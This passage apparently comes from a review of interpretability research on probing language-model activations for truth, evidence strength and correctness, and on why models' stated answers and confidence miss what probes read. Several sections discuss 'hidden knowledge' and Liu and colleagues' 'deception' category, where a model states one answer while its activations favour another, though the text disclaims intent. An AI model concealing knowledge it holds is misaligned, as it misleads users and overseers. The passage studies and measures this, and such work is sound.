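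In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary quiz or search questions did not raise it. The facts in the training questions did not help with the test questions, so the model must have learned something more general. That could be partly a habit of answering "no", which they note is often correct on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, but untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%.

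Their arithmetic experiment is a cleaner test because it includes a comparison without personas. They trained small transformers on equations from four invented speakers. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). In one version, two speakers nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each speaker was truthful about different operators. They trained probes on half the operators and tested them on the rest. In the first version, which had a consistently truthful group, the probes were better at predicting whether the model would answer truthfully.

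In both accounts, models learn about truth because truthful text clusters together. Joshi and colleagues' models can identify a truthful speaker by name or style, but Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model has to compare each claim with memorized facts. Style can't explain the probe results on simple statements, because "The city of Chicago is in Canada" has the same style as its true counterpart.

### Properties that no task required

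Probes can also recover information that was useless for the task a model was trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models with pre-transformer architectures to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the model was trained on a mixture of tenses.

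Most of this information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained earlier on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Information that seems to be a by-product of training on one task may therefore be left over from earlier training.

An artificial task avoids this problem. Models learned to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and a random half of the strings had a "c" inserted. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Shrinking the models' vectors made the "c" harder to detect without affecting task accuracy, so such by-products should be more common in models with longer vectors.

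Some properties are readable even when the network combining the words has had no training at all. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, passed trained word vectors through networks with random weights and probed the results. The table compares the best of these networks with the better of two trained ones:

| Property | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 86.6% | 90.2% |
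| Whether the object is singular or plural | 79.7% | 83.4% |
| Whether two neighboring words have been swapped | 62.9% | 69.4% |
| Whether two clauses have been swapped | 63.1% | 68.9% |

They relate this to Thomas Cover's 1965 result that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a non-linear mapping into a high-dimensional space. Separability alone would not help with new sentences, but a random network also tends to give similar inputs similar outputs. This is enough for properties that depend on particular words, such as tense, but less useful for those that depend on word order.

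Results for untrained language models are similar. According to *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), randomly initialized models mostly pass on the identity of each word. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports considerably lower accuracy for probes on an untrained BERT than on a trained one. The gap can be larger under measures other than accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to communicate the labels given the activations. Probes on random networks were surprisingly accurate, but the labels took far more bits to communicate than with trained networks.

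### Decisions and facts about the world

A model that is about to refuse a question must be in a different state from one that is about to answer it, or its output would be the same. Correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, so no such difference is guaranteed between correct and incorrect answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses this contrast to explain why probes detected refusal much more easily than correctness.

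Kazei wrote 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. They covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure questions, the labels "the model gets this wrong" and "this happened after training" would be almost the same. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147.

The probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Kazei compared them with four baselines that did not use activations: word counts, simple features such as length and any year mentioned, those features plus the subject area, and those plus the expected difficulty. The margins below are over the strongest baseline.

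| What the probe predicts for Qwen3-1.7B | Margin in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | +7.4 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer, events after training only | +9.6 points |
| Correct answer, all questions | +2.4 points |
| Correct answer, events before training ended | +3.0 points |
| Correct answer, obscure facts only | −2.5 points |

The margins for refusal were about four times the variation between test rounds, while those for correctness were within that variation. The refusal signal was strongest at the last layer, and the correctness signal was strongest in the middle of the network. The probes used only the 16 directions along which activations varied most, so they could have missed a weak correctness signal in other directions, though Kazei reports that the results do not depend on using exactly 16.

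Steering also worked for refusal but not for correctness. When Kazei pushed Qwen's activations strongly towards refusal on questions the model had answered wrongly, 97% of the new replies opened with words typical of a refusal. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of the originally correct answers correct. Pushing along the correctness direction had no comparable effect.

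However, only 30% of the replies Kazei steered towards refusal were refusals. In most of the others, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and then answered anyway. Writing the opening words for the model, without changing its activations, gave about the same refusal rate. So the direction controls how the reply opens more than whether the model refuses. This also makes the probe's success less surprising, because the last layer's activation at the end of the prompt determines the next token, and Qwen's refusals nearly all begin "As of my knowledge cutoff".

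The contrast was less clear in other models. The margin for refusal on these questions was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it didn't answer correctly, so a baseline could predict most refusals from the year in the question.

Llama also had a strong correctness signal. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, its probe beat the baselines by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B. When Kazei tested Llama's probes on datasets they weren't trained on, they kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the most common label.

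Kazei suggests this is because Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. To do that, a model needs some internal sign that an answer is likely to be wrong, so the training would lead it to use an answer's likely truth in deciding whether to refuse. The published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma mention no such step. The three model families differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but the result does show that some models can encode a property even though models in general need not.

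### What best explains truth probes

Truth probes transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, where text classifiers fail, so word cues can't explain the best results on truth. Truth also isn't a by-product that a random network would preserve, because Bao and colleagues' probes were close to chance on a copy of Llama with random weights. The decision explanation applies when a prompt asks the model to label a statement true or false, but probes also work on bare statements the model hasn't been asked to judge.

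Learning to predict text is the best remaining explanation. It fits the better transfer in larger models, the effects of steering, and Kumar and colleagues' finding that training on invented documents moved the truth direction. A model that learns which claims go together in its training text should follow that text, whether or not the text is accurate.

But the toy model explains only part of the finding. It detects whether an attribute matches a subject, and a negated statement such as "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" is true because they don't match. A match detector is therefore closer to the association feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed, or to Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction, than to a general truth direction. A real model must also combine the match with the word "not". This fits the finding that the directions for plain and negated statements align only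 in later layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

### What best explains evidence-strength probes

The results for the grade probes fit an explanation based on word cues much better. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, performance rose over roughly the first third of the layers and then levelled off. Some rise is inevitable, because the last token's activation contains only that token at the input and attention then adds information from the other words. If the model were retrieving research on the claim and estimating its strength, we might expect performance to keep improving in the middle layers. The lack of later improvement is only weak evidence against this, since retrieval can also begin early.

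The advantage of small models is evidence against the prediction explanation, because larger models should have learned more about medical research. It is also evidence against the by-product explanation, under which longer vectors should preserve more incidental information. But overfitting could have hidden an improvement in the larger models. Wieting and Kiela saw signs of overfitting on a few tasks when they made their random networks' vectors very long.

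Word cues would also explain why the probes failed to transfer between grading schemes, but probes for real evidence strength might have failed too, because the schemes grade different things. Steering along the grade direction did no better than steering along random directions, which is consistent with both the word-cue and by-product explanations.

Tayebi Arasteh compared the scores that different models' probes gave the same claims and found a median rank correlation of 0.393 across the 231 pairs of models. The individual scores had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the grades. If two probes' scores had only the grades in common, we would expect a correlation of about 0.37² = 0.14 between them. The probes must therefore share something else, such as which claims they get wrong. The obvious candidate is the wording of the claims rather than anything deeper, since every model read the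 same text and every probe trained on the same labels.

The decision explanation hardly applies here, because the models were not about to state a grade when the probe read their activations. The activations came from bare claims, and Tayebi Arasteh asked the models for grades in a separate prompt.

Predicting the next token would probably reward tracking evidence strength to some extent. Systematic reviews often follow a finding with a statement of its certainty, and reports of small trials tend to add that more research is needed. A model that tracked how well research supports a claim would predict these sentences better. Well-supported claims may also appear near each other, for example in guidelines, as true claims do in the toy model.

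Training probably rewards a model less for representing evidence strength than for representing truth, however. Evidence strength affects only a few later words, and the text often contains easier clues to them, such as the number of patients or the phrase "pilot study". If a model already uses those clues, a signal for evidence strength that works across topics would improve its predictions little. There is even less reason to expect a signal for the grades in this study, most of which come from an automated score for one trial's risk of bias. That risk depends partly on whether researchers concealed which treatment each patient would get, but this rarely changes the words that come next.

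Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment Ravfogel and colleagues ran on Llama. They would put several weakly supported or several strongly supported claims before a new claim, matching the two sets in wording, subject and truth. If the model tracks evidence strength, it should give cautious continuations a higher probability after the weakly supported claims.

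## Why models do not state what a probe can read

When a model misreports a property that a probe can read, the size of the gap depends on whether researchers compare the probe with the model's written answer or with its output probabilities. The written answer leaves out much of the information in those probabilities, and in several recent studies the probabilities contained most of the information that had seemed hidden.

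### The claim that models know more than they show

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The researchers compared the probes with two kinds of score that need only the model's output. The first uses the logits or probabilities of the tokens in the reply. The second, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when it is shown its answer and asked whether it is correct.

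The table gives the AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones, using the best version of each output score.

| Model | Task | Token scores | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Who a pronoun refers to | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
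| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Who a pronoun refers to | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The probe did best every time, though sometimes by only a few hundredths. On tasks that needed different skills from its training tasks, it did no better than the token scores. Orgad and colleagues also report cases in which the activations favored the correct answer but the model frequently generated a wrong one.

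*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines this idea precisely. Each question has a set of correct and incorrect answers, and every answer gets a score. Knowledge is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs, so if the correct answer scores higher in five of them, knowledge is 5/6. A model has *hidden knowledge* if scores computed from its activations give a clearly higher share than any scores computed from its output probabilities.

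They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing. A linear probe beat the best output score by a relative average of 40%, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

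This is better evidence than a comparison with written answers. The score ranks answers to the same question, so a model's general tendency to say "True" can't create the gap. But the probe learned from about 2,000 labeled questions, while the output scores used no labels, so the comparison is uneven.

### How probes and answers come to disagree

Labels matter a great deal in an earlier study of the same problem. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined individual disagreements between probes and answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In their example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe gives that answer only a 0.1 chance of being correct. They describe three ways in which a probe can come out ahead:

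- *Confabulation*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some questions and the model does better on others.
- *"Deception"*: the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. (They use the word only because others had, and make no claim about intentions.)

Only "deception" describes a model that represents one answer internally and outputs another. It was common in just one of the three datasets, where the probe also made many errors. Much of the probes' success came from better calibration. Their probabilities matched how often they were right more closely than the models' probabilities did, which were often too extreme.

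The models' answers also contained information that the probes missed. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe was 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, so that the model, like the probe, had been trained on labeled examples. Asking the fine-tuned model directly was 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points more accurate than probing the original model on two datasets, and 1.7 points less accurate on the third. A probe may therefore be more accurate than a model's answers largely because its labeled examples teach it what the dataset counts as correct.

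### An answer is one number and a threshold

Villuri and colleagues followed the information from a model's activations to its answer to find where it gets lost. Suppose a model must answer YES or NO. Its last step multiplies the final activation h by one vector for each token, which gives the two logits. The output margin is the difference between them:

m = u_YES·h − u_NO·h = (u_YES − u_NO)·h

If the model picks the more probable answer, it outputs YES when m is above 0 and NO when m is below 0. A linear probe does the same calculation, with one direction and one threshold. But a researcher fits the probe's direction and threshold to examples of the task, while the model's direction comes from its general training and its threshold is always 0.

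Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, and three invalid ones have margins of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4. All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and is right half the time. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, so the margin's AUROC is 0.89. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2.7 gives the right answer in five of the six cases.

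Comparing the margin with a probe can therefore show why a model's answers are uninformative. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Nothing, because there is little to recover |

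"Concealed" means only that the model's output direction doesn't capture the information, not that the model is hiding anything. Real cases can also be mixed, with some of the information in the margin and more in the activations.

### The model that always answered YES

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually an added or removed negation. The probe had an AUROC of 0.964, and the margin, which needed no training, had 0.887. Most of the information about validity had therefore reached the output, but it was lost at the threshold because the margins were centered 4.6 standard deviations above 0 and all of them were positive.

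Changing a single threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures in the data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid. Burns and colleagues had made a similar adjustment to their models' answers in 2022. The probe was still more accurate, at 89.8%, so some information was available only from the activations.

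Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the constant. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above 0 to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The margin's AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly corrected the model's preference for YES and did little to improve its logic. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could achieve that, so reasoning probably adds new computation.

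The preference for YES depends heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of five models, several phrasings, different answer words and both orders of the options, accuracy fell as the margins moved away from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margins' ability to rank conclusions varied much less. The preference can appear before the training that makes chatbots agreeable, since the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, which has not had that training, had margins centered 2.6 standard deviations above 0.

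The probe relied partly on cues other than logic. When the researchers removed the premises from the input, its AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so many invalid conclusions must have looked implausible on their own. But when the invalid conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, removing the premises cut AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so in those cases the probe did depend on whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

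### Larger models lose answers in other ways

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could write freely, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues present the fitted threshold as a repair that raises its score to 94.2%. But choosing the more probable of the two words gives 94.3% without any fitting, so the threshold was already about right and the problem was the format of the replies.

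With the 8B model, the probe's lead over the margin had shrunk to 0.008. A probe was still useful on difficult cases, choosing the correct verdict for 63.4% of the 82 questions that the 4B model answered wrongly.

Models failed differently when the answer words had no natural meaning. The researchers asked them to reply "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The information had reached the output with its sign reversed, which changing the threshold could not fix.

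Models can also give unreliable verdicts when an answer word is used against its usual meaning. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.479 when "No" meant that an answer was correct, compared with 0.754 when "0" meant correct. Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts were much better with "No", at 0.802.

Researchers can also measure the output badly. According to *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), one software library calculates P(True) at a point where the model is about to write something else. On 500 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-14B's most probable next token at that point was always a letter from A to D. For Qwen3-4B, the library's score had an AUROC of 0.423 on these questions and 0.185 on trivia, both below chance.

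An error like this makes the output look uninformative and exaggerates a probe's advantage. In Orgad and colleagues' study, Mistral's P(True) score of 0.45 on pronouns is also below chance. A similar error could explain this, although the model may have judged those answers badly.

### Mazes and free writing

A method for finding hidden information should sometimes find none. Villuri and colleagues tested this with descriptions of an ant moving on a grid, such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", each followed by a claim about where the ant ends up. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone could not reveal whether the claim was true. A probe given only the claimed position scored exactly 0.500.

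Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so there was almost no signal to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead on these shorter paths was larger than on the logic questions, which suggests that output probabilities may miss more when a model has only partly worked out the answer.

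The researchers also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Two other language models judged whether the conclusions were correct. For Qwen3-4B, a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.947 on new problems. A probe on the activations reached 0.818, and combining the two gave no improvement over the classifier. The models often failed by writing fragments, so errors were easy to recognize from the text.

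When the researchers labeled conclusions by keyword overlap instead of using the judges, the probe appeared to work well partly because the labels depended on the wording.

These results are a reason for caution about free-writing experiments such as Orgad and colleagues', but they don't refute them. A complete but wrong name given in answer to a trivia question has fewer visible clues than half a logical conclusion, so a similar classifier might do much worse on trivia answers.

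### The evidence grades that models state

In the clinical study, Tayebi Arasteh asked each model to rate the evidence behind a claim as high, moderate, low or very low. One version of the prompt had no examples, and another had two labeled examples of each grade. The table compares the medians.

| | Stated, no examples | Stated, eight examples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22.2% | 21.8% | 47.1% |
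| Rank correlation with the assigned grade | −0.034 | 0.075 | 0.342 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 25%, so the stated grades were useless for predicting the assigned ones. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry an ordered signal for evidence strength that they do not express.

A simpler explanation for much of the difference in accuracy is that the probe learned from 14,425 labeled claims, whereas the models saw at most eight. A probe can learn from the labels that nearly half the claims are "low" and that "high" is rare, which a model can't learn from an instruction that only lists the four grades. The probe's accuracy depends on this advantage, since always answering "low" would be slightly more accurate than the median probe.

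The grading convention also makes the task harder. Most of the claims report randomized trials, which start at "high" under GRADE, but the study never graded these claims above "moderate". A model that applied GRADE sensibly would often be marked wrong, and eight examples are hardly enough for it to learn the study's own rules.

The difference in rank correlation is more informative because it doesn't depend on how often each grade occurs. But the probe was trained on thousands of labeled examples, so it could learn which claims the study's sources grade higher. A word-count classifier trained on the same labels predicted the grades better than any of the probes. Since that classifier also outperformed the models' stated grades, the comparison reveals little about the models themselves.

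### Which regime are the clinical models in?

We can't tell why these models don't state what a probe can read, because Tayebi Arasteh scored the words they wrote and not their logits. We therefore can't make the comparison between margin and probe used to diagnose Qwen3-0.6B, and the available clues conflict.

Some of these differences suggest miscalibration. With no examples in the prompt, the probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the models on "low" and "very low" claims, but 14 points less accurate on "moderate" ones. With eight examples, the probes were 25 points more accurate on "moderate" claims and about 20 points less accurate on "high" ones. Tayebi Arasteh attributes these differences to the models' tendency to default to particular grades. Villuri and colleagues' models also favored different answers depending on the prompt.

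However, a preference for one grade shouldn't remove all correlation from answers that still vary. If a model favoured "moderate" but its logits reflected the assigned grades, its occasional "low" answers should mostly be for weaker claims. The near-zero correlation suggests that the logits contained little information about these grades, or that the models mapped that information to the wrong words. Adding examples also helped far less than on the logic questions.

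The study excluded the models most likely to show miscalibration. Six of the 22 models failed to give usable grades without examples, either because more than 80% of their answers were the same grade or because fewer than half contained a readable grade. One of the six was Qwen3-0.6B, which had answered YES to every logic question even though its margin was informative.

Tayebi Arasteh argues that these exclusions make the reported gap conservative. That holds for a model that always answered "high", which would have widened the gap, but one that always answered "low" would have narrowed it.

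A better test would take the logits for the four grades just before the model answers and convert them into probabilities. These give an expected score between 1 and 4, calculated the same way as the probe's. Researchers would also train a probe on activations from the grading prompt, because the existing probes used activations from bare claims. If both scores ranked the claims well, the models would be miscalibrated, and adjusting the logits by fitted constants should improve their answers. If only the probe's score did, the information would be concealed. If neither did, the information would be absent from the activations at that point.

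Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning test would also help, because it would train the models on the same labels as the probe. Any "concealed" information would still need to predict those labels better than word counts do before it could be considered a hidden assessment of the evidence.

### Stated confidence is a weak comparison

Probes usually predict whether a model's answer is right better than the model's stated confidence does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) tested five open models on facts, logic and math. After the models had answered, the probes' AUROC was 0.07 to 0.15 higher than that of stated confidence. These probes, like others, were trained on labeled answers.

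But stated confidence may not be a model's best estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without extended reasoning, the ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68. The calibrated probability of the chosen answer did better, at 0.62 to 0.80.

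The ratings predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness. Across models and datasets, the median AUROC for the choice was 0.13 higher than for correctness when models rated themselves in words, and 0.20 higher when they used numbers. When the answer's probability was used as the predictor instead, the difference was 0.02. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the answer's probability could explain, the remainder still predicted the choice but was close to chance on correctness. A stated 90% may therefore reflect how ready a model is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

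The confidence a model states seems to depend on information it stores soon after answering. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* reports that steering at the token just after the answer raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated. Steering at the first token of the answer did not.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the same separation in the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one linear probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another predicted its stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions was below 0.04, which Miao and Ungar take as evidence that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. A cosine near 0 is weak evidence for this, as it was for the grade and truth directions. The probes also used activations from different prompts,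 one asking for an answer and the other for a confidence rating.

In their second comparison, they calculated difference-of-means directions for accuracy and stated confidence under the same prompt. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Chance can't explain a cosine that far from zero in thousands of dimensions. When the model did both tasks, the direction for higher stated confidence tended to point away from the direction for correct answers.

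On math problems, steering Llama-3.1-8B along the confidence direction raised its average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 18%. Miao and Ungar used steering to correct the model's stated confidence. A probe estimated how likely the answer was to be correct, and steering moved the stated confidence towards that estimate, which improved calibration by a factor of 4 to 7. The activations therefore contained better information than the model's stated confidence did. But extracting that information took a probe trained on labeled answers, so the model may have been unable to state the same estimate by itself.

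A probe can also be wrong when it disagrees with what a model says. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) trained a probe to predict correctness from models' first answers and kept it fixed while the conversation continued. When a user simply asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, the model repeated many of its mistakes, and the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 such questions. A reliable probe for correctness should not score a wrong answer higher because the model repeated it. Four other models did not show this pattern on new questions, so it may be specific to certain models.

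### How much activations add to output probabilities

Probes often lose some or all of their advantage when researchers compare them with the model's output probabilities instead of its stated confidence. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* is the clearest example. It tests 12 models of 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using a difference-of-means direction computed from 50 labeled questions. On three general-knowledge benchmarks, the model's own probabilities for the answer letters were more accurate than the direction in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. Logistic regression did no better than the difference of means.

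TruthfulQA was the exception, with the direction beating the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A direction calculated from the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy, so the probe was mostly detecting whether each answer sounded true on its own. The models' choices were more vulnerable to popular misconceptions. The advantage vanished in Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests that larger models make better use of this information when they answer.

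Adding activations to output scores is a fairer test than replacing the scores with activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen model and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 and 0.060. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004, but the output scores alone were already close to perfect.

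*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) finds a larger remainder. Across 14 models, controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of a probe's signal on average, and the rest could not be recovered from the output. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training, which might explain why Gemma and Llama differed so much in Gekhman and colleagues' study.

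Some of the best evidence that models hold information they do not state comes from errors they have not been asked about. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems with a mistake already written into an earlier step. Probes detected the mistake with an AUROC above 0.98, while none of six measures of uncertainty in the output exceeded 0.694. The ordinary chatbots never hedged. A probe trained on four kinds of mistake also recognized the fifth, with an AUROC above 0.91.

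However, the same probe couldn't predict whether the mistake would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The output measures were also a poor match for the probe, because they recorded uncertainty about the next tokens, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong number it is copying. A closer comparison would be to ask the model whether the earlier step was right and record the output margin.

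*Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) also found a gap for numbers, such as county unemployment and company assets. A linear model trained on the activations with only a few dozen labeled examples often beat the language model's written estimates, especially for less common statistics. Some of that advantage could come from the labels, which can teach the linear model a statistic's usual range. But *Revealing economic facts* also reports better estimates for some statistics without any labels for them, by transferring what the linear model had learned from other statistics, so labels for the target statistic can't explain the whole gap.

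Information that a model's output probabilities miss may still be evident from the text it writes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used a probe to predict whether a small model would solve a logic problem from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. When one attempt at a question was correct and another was wrong, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, so it detected more than the question's difficulty. But a separate language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well.

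In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used probes on the question alone to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, a probe on another model's activations did about as well as a probe on the model's own activations. Much of what such probes detect may therefore be information about the question that many models share, rather than private knowledge that one model fails to report.

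### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools try to describe activations in words, so that researchers don't have to train a probe for each property. Researchers can ask them open-ended questions about what an activation contains. Unlike a probe, such a tool could reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. But a tool that describes a medical claim as "weakly supported" might have inferred this from the claim's wording, so researchers would still need to compare its descriptions with those of a model that reads only the text.
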